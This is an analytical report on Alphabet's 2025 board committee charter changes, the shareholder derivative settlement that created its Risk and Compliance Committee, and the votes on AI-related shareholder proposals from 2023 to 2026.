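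On 22 October 2025, Alphabet's board revised the Audit Committee's charter and adopted one for a new Risk and Compliance Committee. The current charters are titled *Audit Committee* and *Risk and Compliance Committee*.

| Charter | Risks covered | Human rights named? | AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and Compliance Committee, before October 2025 | Major risks, with a list from finance and privacy to competition and reputation | Yes | No |
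| Audit Committee, revised 22 October 2025 | Major risks in general; specifically finance, operations and infrastructure | No | No |
| Risk and Compliance Committee, adopted 22 October 2025 | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; compliance with laws | No | No |

SHARE says Alphabet "amended" both charters to remove human rights, but the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter was new and had no such wording to remove. The board could have moved the wording into it but did not.

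The new committee can still consider human rights, because its charter covers "social or political issues significant to the Company's operations" and a serious abuse would probably also create legal or reputational risk. But these categories concern risks to Alphabet, so an advertising practice that harmed users without exposing the company to lawsuits or bad publicity would fit them less easily than it fit the old list.

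The board changed how it described its human rights oversight before the charters changed. In its April 2025 reply to SHARE, the board still said that the Audit Committee oversaw human rights risks, but it no longer said that the charter codified this. By then Alphabet had agreed to rewrite the charter as part of a legal settlement. The board may have left out the mention of the charter because of that agreement, or just to shorten its reply.

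### The lawsuit behind the new committee

The Risk and Compliance Committee came from the settlement of a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. Two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for Bucks County employees, brought the suit in December 2021. They accused Alphabet's directors and officers of being responsible for anticompetitive practices in search, advertising and the Google Play app store. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

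The two sides agreed on the substance in March 2025 and filed the *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 30 May. It required the board to:

- remove "certain regulatory and compliance matters" from the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter;
- rename that body the Audit Committee;
- create a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee regulatory and compliance matters.

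Alphabet also promised to spend at least $500 million on compliance over a period of up to ten years. Insurance Journal (2025) listed the separate board committee among the settlement's changes. At a hearing on 8 July in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), Judge Rita Lin called the committee one of the deal's three main elements.

The judge gave final approval on 30 September, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that she entered judgment on 22 October, the date on both charters.

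The settlement's provisions on compliance and board oversight mention neither AI nor human rights. They explain why the board created the committee and narrowed the old charter, but not why human rights disappeared from both texts. The settlement did not require that removal, which appears to have been the board's own decision. The board did not explain it in its 2026 reply to SHARE.

Investors had sought a risk committee earlier, in a proposal the Investor Alliance for Human Rights published in January 2023. The alliance argued that concerns about privacy, content, transparency and AI cast doubt on the Audit and Compliance Committee's ability to oversee them. A proposal with the same opening text received 8.4% of the vote that year, according to ICCR (2023). Nothing in the settlement connects the new committee with that proposal or with Trillium's, and the pension funds had sued more than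 a year before either proposal.

Shareholders reading the 2026 proxy statement could easily have missed this history. In his opening letter, board chair John Hennessy described the committee as "reflecting our Board's commitment to robust oversight" and linked it to issues raised by emerging technology, but he did not mention the lawsuit. SHARE's proposal did mention the settlement, but misused it as an example of what weak AI governance can cost, since the case was about competition law.

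### Full board or committee?

In 2026 the board argued that AI was too central to Alphabet to be assigned to one committee. Alphabet said the full board discussed AI strategy "regularly and extensively," so every director shared responsibility for it, including for human rights risks. Committees examined particular risks more closely and reported back. The board also pointed to its technical expertise, especially that of Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai, and said the committees' broad charters let them adapt as risks changed.

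SHARE's proposal asked the committee to review AI matters and bring the significant ones to the full board, which is how Alphabet says its other committees already work. It would not have excluded the directors who know most about the technology. There is a strong case for keeping AI strategy with the full board, since those directors should be involved and decisions about which models to build and how much to spend on them affect the whole company.

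The expertise argument also has the drawback that Pichai, Page and Brin are not independent directors. Pichai runs the company whose AI the board is supposed to oversee, and Page and Brin control it. The Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee consist entirely of independent directors, who can question management without the chief executive present. Their charters also give these committees a standing duty, whereas shareholders must rely on the board's assurance that it discusses AI and human rights often enough.

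The board's account leaves some doubt about who has that duty now. The board said the Risk and Compliance Committee handles AI-related risks "as needed." But the committee's charter excludes risks that the full board oversees directly, and the board says it oversees AI directly. Naming AI in either charter would have cleared this up.

SHARE asked for the Audit Committee to oversee AI and human rights. This was an awkward fit because the board had just moved legal, policy and reputational risks to the Risk and Compliance Committee, leaving the Audit Committee with finance, operations and infrastructure. The choice might have mattered little in practice, because the same three directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, sit on both committees, and Ferguson chairs each.

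### The weak vote in 2026

SHARE's oversight proposal received 3.7% of the vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises institutional investors on how to vote. That figure appears to include the founders' votes, as does Glass Lewis' 31.2% for the equal-voting proposal. If so, the oversight proposal received about 11% of the outside vote.

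Glass Lewis attributes the result to investors' reluctance to override a board unless the proponent "has identified a clear problem" and offers a sensible solution. It adds that investors may worry about audit committees having to oversee too many new risks. Both explanations are plausible, but Glass Lewis inferred them from the results and cites no survey of the investors who voted.

The first explanation applies more to the proposal's remedy than to the problem it identified. SHARE had pointed to a specific problem that was easy to check, the removal of human rights from the charter. Its remedy was weaker because it would have given the Audit Committee more work less than eight months after Alphabet had created another committee to reduce its workload. Investors who shared SHARE's concern could reasonably have voted no for that reason. Overload is probably a concern at Alphabet even without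 SHARE's proposal, because the company divided the work between two committees without adding directors to do it.

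## What did investors ask about training data and bias, and why did support for the AI proposals differ so much?

The AI proposal with the most support at Alphabet in 2026 concerned the data Google uses to build its models. The proposal, from the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative advocacy group, received 12.3% of the vote, more than three times the share for SHARE's oversight proposal. A year earlier, a proposal on religious and political bias in generative AI from Inspire Investing, a firm that invests on biblical principles, received only 0.46%.

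### NLPC's request

NLPC filed its proposal in 2025 and again in 2026 without changing a word of the request. It wanted Alphabet to publish a report within a year of the meeting, and update it annually, covering:

- the risks to the company's operations and finances, and to public welfare, from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing, training and deploying AI;
- the steps Alphabet takes to reduce those risks;
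- how it measures whether the steps work.

Apart from the subject, this is almost exactly what Arjuna Capital had asked for on misinformation in 2024.

NLPC argued that AI developers need more high-quality data than the public internet can supply, which tempts them to obtain it improperly. In 2026 it identified personal information collected online, copyrighted works, and confidential business information that users enter into AI tools as at risk. For the last of these, it cited a Forbes article whose title refers to "unauthorized AI tools" creating weaknesses inside companies. Employees who paste secrets into a chatbot create a problem for their employer, but that doesn't show that a developer trained a model on those secrets.

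NLPC's evidence about Google mostly concerned older privacy disputes. It pointed to the company's ties with US intelligence agencies, its decision to keep third-party cookies in Chrome, and its settlement of a lawsuit over tracking people who browsed in "private" mode. NLPC mentioned $5 billion in connection with that lawsuit, but this was the amount the plaintiffs sought. In the settlement, Google agreed to delete the data. Only one item, an Irish inquiry into one of Google's AI models on behalf of the European Union, dealt directly with AI. On copyright, NLPC cited a lawsuit by authors against Microsoft and OpenAI.

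NLPC also made a commercial argument, in one sentence, that developers that use data ethically would "reap the benefits of consumer trust" and the others would suffer. It supported this with a Pew Research Center summary of Americans' views on data privacy. A survey of attitudes is weak evidence that careful companies will win customers, because people can worry about privacy and still use the product.

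### Records, opt-outs and security

The board's most relevant answer was about record-keeping. In its 2025 reply, Alphabet said that Google keeps a comprehensive record of all its AI models and applications, and tracks in detail where their data came from and how Google used it. Google designed the tracking to meet its own standards and new laws such as the EU's AI Act. A company needs records like these to tell whether it obtained its data properly, but the board didn't disclose what Google's records showed. It called the system "auditable" without saying whether anyone outside Google had audited it.

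The board also cited Google-Extended, a control that Google introduced in 2023 to let website publishers keep their sites out of its AI training. The control helps publishers who know about it and use it, but it is less help to someone whose personal details appear on another person's website. The board did not say what happens to material that Google collected before a publisher opted out.

The third main item was the Secure AI Framework, a set of practices for protecting AI systems from attack. Google has promoted it across the industry through the Coalition for Secure AI, whose founding members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework has little to do with NLPC's main concern, because a model can be secure from attack even if it was trained on books copied without permission.

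The board did not mention copyright in its 2025 or 2026 reply. It also did not answer the last part of the request, about how Alphabet measures whether its safeguards work.

### A softer reply in 2026

Alphabet reused most of its reply the following year, which makes the edits easy to see.

| Subject | 2025 reply | 2026 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Work with other organizations on privacy and security | "informed by our AI Principles" | No mention of the AI Principles |
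| Tracking of data | "ensuring transparency and accountability" | "enhancing transparency and accountability" |
| Oversight of data in generative AI launches | "to ensure compliance with" ethical and legal standards | "in line with" those standards |
| Secure AI Framework | Covers "all of our AI work" | Covers "our AI work" |
| Monitoring of new rules and risks | To "ensure long-term compliance" | To "facilitate long-term compliance" |
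| Publisher opt-outs | Names Google-Extended and the products it covers | Refers to expanding controls for "various Google products" |

"Enhance" and "facilitate" are weaker commitments than "ensure" because they commit Google only to helping bring about a result. The edits look like cautious drafting by lawyers, and they don't show that Google changed how it handles data. But they left shareholders with fewer firm commitments to hold the company to. The board still cited the AI Principles in its 2026 replies on misinformation and board oversight, so it had not stopped using them altogether.

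### The bias proposal

Inspire filed the 2025 bias proposal on behalf of shareholder William C. Cunningham. The proposal asked Alphabet to report within a year on how it oversees the risk that its generative AI is biased against religious or political views, and on whether such bias could affect people's civil rights.

Inspire objected that rules against "misinformation" and "hate speech" were so vague that AI companies could use them to suppress discussion of subjects such as COVID-19, women's sports and abortion. It presented Arjuna's misinformation proposal as part of a push for more censorship, although Arjuna had asked only for a report. Inspire also blamed heavy-handed restrictions for Gemini's inaccurate historical images, which Arjuna had treated as an example of AI producing falsehoods. Inspire gave no figure for how often Google's models refused or slanted answers on the subjects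 it listed.

Inspire also quoted the promise in the 2018 AI Principles to avoid "creating or reinforcing unfair bias." The filing deadline was in late December 2024, so the promise was still in force when Inspire wrote its proposal. Google replaced the principles in February 2025. In its April reply, the board cited "our recently updated long-standing AI Principles" as a sign of the company's commitment to users of every viewpoint, but didn't quote them.

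The rest of the reply relied on Google's published account of its approach to the Gemini app and on model cards, short documents that describe how a model was built and tested and what it is meant to be used for. The board said the card for Gemini 1.5 Pro covered tests for "representational harms," which generally means harm from the way a model portrays groups of people. These tests relate to Inspire's concern, but the board cited no test of whether Gemini treats competing political or religious views evenly.

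### The results

*Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech*, a Bloomberg Law report from 6 June 2025, reported that all three of that year's AI proposals had failed. The table below covers all four years. Its vote counts come from Alphabet's published results for 2023, its *Form 8-K* (2024), and the Form 8-K totals in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* for 2026. Percentages exclude abstentions.

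| Year | Subject | Proponent | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support as counted | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Targeted advertising | SHARE | 2,281 | 10,381 | 18.0% | 60% |
| 2023 | Algorithm disclosures | Not named in the results | 2,178 | 10,618 | 17.0% | 55% |
| 2024 | AI Principles and board oversight | Trillium | 935 | 11,693 | 7.4% | 24% |
| 2024 | Misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 2,223 | 10,396 | 17.6% | 56% |
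| 2024 | AI-driven advertising | SHARE | 2,342 | 10,276 | 18.6% | 59% |
| 2025 | Religious and political bias | Inspire Investing | ≈57 | ≈12,370 | 0.46% | ≈1.5% |
| 2025 | Data use | NLPC | ≈1,540 | ≈10,880 | 12.4% | ≈40% |
| 2025 | AI-driven advertising | SHARE | ≈1,780 | ≈10,650 | 14.3% | ≈46% |
| 2026 | Water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 185 | 12,131 | 1.5% | 5% |
| 2026 | Data privacy | Zevin Asset Management | 744 | 11,588 | 6.0% | 19% |
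| 2026 | Board oversight of AI | SHARE | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 12% |
| 2026 | Misinformation | Vancity | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 29% |
| 2026 | Data use | NLPC | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.3% | 38% |

The 2025 counts are estimates that apply the published percentages to a turnout midway between 2024's and 2026's. The two 2023 proposals did not have AI in their titles, but both dealt with automated systems that select what people see.

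Two of the 2026 proposals were only partly about AI. Inspire asked for a report on the water Alphabet uses to develop AI. Zevin asked how gaps in Google's control of user and customer data could help governments with surveillance, censorship or profiling.

The last column again assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. For 2023 and 2024, it uses the votes against the equal-voting proposal in place of the Class B total, since nearly all of those votes probably came from Class B. The same substitution would give 30% instead of 29% for the 2026 misinformation proposal.

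Proponents' estimates for the earlier years are lower. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) gives 45.7% for the misinformation proposal, compared with 56% in the table. Open MIC excluded only the super-voting shares of the founders and a small group of insiders, which works out to about 7.8 billion votes. It therefore counted the remaining Class B holders as independent investors. SHARE's figure of 48.1% for the 2024 advertising proposal is consistent with the same method. So whether these proposals won a majority of outside votes depends on whether the remaining Class B holders count as outsiders, and on how they voted.

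The choice of method also affects the trend. Measured the same way in both years, the advertising proposal lost between a fifth and a quarter of its support from 2024 to 2025. Comparing SHARE's 48.1% for 2024 with the table's 46% for 2025 hides most of this drop because the two figures measure different things.

### Why data use did so much better than bias

One of the two 2025 proposals received about 27 times as much support as the other, even though both came from conservative filers, appeared on the same ballot and asked only for a report. Both filers also sent letters asking other shareholders for their votes.

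The proxy adviser Glass Lewis had told its clients to vote for the data use proposal and against the bias proposal. In its *Proxy Paper Alphabet Inc* (2025), Glass Lewis reasoned that more disclosure on data would help shareholders understand how Alphabet manages AI risks. It also supported SHARE's advertising proposal because it thought an independent review could benefit shareholders. It opposed the bias proposal because it found that Inspire had not made a compelling case that the board had failed in its oversight or that Alphabet had ignored the ethics of AI.

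Glass Lewis treated the subject of the bias proposal as important to investors. Its list of financially material topics for Alphabet's industry puts freedom of expression in the same category as data privacy and advertising standards. Its recommendations differed because it thought some proponents had shown the need for a report better than others.

The votes match this advice, but that doesn't prove the advice caused them. Investors may have read the proposals and reached the same view, or followed Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), Glass Lewis' main rival. Large fund managers also have their own voting policies, and a few of them can change the result substantially. BlackRock's 2.5% of the total voting power in 2026 amounted to about 9% of the outside votes cast. If its stake was similar in 2025, BlackRock could not have fully supported the bias proposal, which received about 1.5%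 of the outside vote.

Before the 2026 meeting, three smaller European managers, Comgest, Kutxabank Gestion and Anima, declared their support for Vancity's misinformation proposal, according to PRI. Anima said an independent assessment would help the company and its shareholders judge whether current measures worked and find gaps in them. PRI reports that Anima backed Zevin's data privacy proposal on similar grounds, while Kutxabank Gestion opposed it without giving a reason. Three managers are too few to account for the result, but Anima's reasoning may explain why requests for evidence about safeguards can attract investors who have no dispute with the board.

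### What the wording and the politics explain

Requests for information generally did better than requests to change how the board works. Trillium's oversight proposal received 7.4% support, the lowest for any AI proposal in 2024, and SHARE's received 3.7%, one of the two lowest in 2026. Unlike a new committee duty, a report doesn't require directors to change how they organize themselves, and it leaves them free to decide what to do next.

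This can't be the whole explanation, since the bias and water proposals also asked for reports and received less support than either oversight proposal. The breadth of NLPC's request probably helped. Investors could support it out of concern about privacy, copyright lawsuits, European regulation or government surveillance without sharing NLPC's politics. Supporting Inspire's proposal came closer to taking a political side, because Inspire treated rules against misinformation and hate speech as censorship.

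Other votes in 2026 also suggest that investors were willing to support a conservative filer when they liked the request. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, conservative groups filed four of that year's ten shareholder proposals. The proposals on viewpoint diversity and "politicized" content moderation received about 0.2% of the vote each, while NLPC's received 12.3%.

Inspire's water proposal fits this account less well. Water use is a common concern of environmental investors, and Trillium's proposal on Alphabet's climate goals received 7.3% at the same meeting, yet Inspire's proposal received 1.5%. Glass Lewis calculated the same average for Inspire's five proposals across all companies in the first half of 2024. The filer's reputation may matter after all, or Inspire may make a weaker case than other filers whatever the subject.

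### The falling average

Support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Part of the fall comes from changes in what was on the ballot, because the averages cover different proposals each year. Investors may also have been losing interest in AI risk.

This accounts for most of the change between 2025 and 2026. Glass Lewis gives results in both years for three repeated proposals:

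- NLPC's data use proposal at Alphabet went from 12.4% to 12.3%.
- The same proposal at Meta went from 9.9% to 10.2%.
- A proposal at Amazon, on how AI and data centers affect its emissions targets, went from 20.1% to 18.4%.

Their average slipped from 14.1% to 13.6%. If support for all AI proposals had fallen at that rate, the three-company average would have gone from 9.8% to about 9.5%, well above the actual 7.6%. The rest of the decline came from less popular proposals being added to the ballots and more popular ones being dropped. At Amazon, for example, a proposal for a worker-oriented advisory council on AI received 0.001% support. That one result pulled the average of the ten or eleven AI proposals down from about 8.4% to 7.6%.

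The larger fall, between 2024 and 2025, was at least partly due to investors withdrawing support, not just to a change in the proposals. SHARE's advertising proposal hardly changed, yet its support at Alphabet dropped from 18.6% to 14.3%. Average support for all Alphabet's AI proposals fell further, from 14.5% to 9.0%. If the other 2024 proposals had lost support at the same rate as SHARE's, the average would have been about 11.2%. This suggests that lost support explains about three fifths of the fall at Alphabet and the change of proposals about two fifths, though the estimate rests on a single repeated proposal. The 2025 ballot included a new bias proposal from Inspire but no longer included the one on misinformation. A proposal on misinformation had won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta in 2024, by Open MIC's count.

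The three-company average also depends on where investors file their proposals. Amazon has no founder-controlled class of shares that can outvote other investors, so a proposal supported by 38% of outside investors can get close to 38% of the vote there but only 12% at Alphabet. When more of a year's AI proposals are filed at Alphabet and Meta, the average will be lower even if investors' views stay the same.
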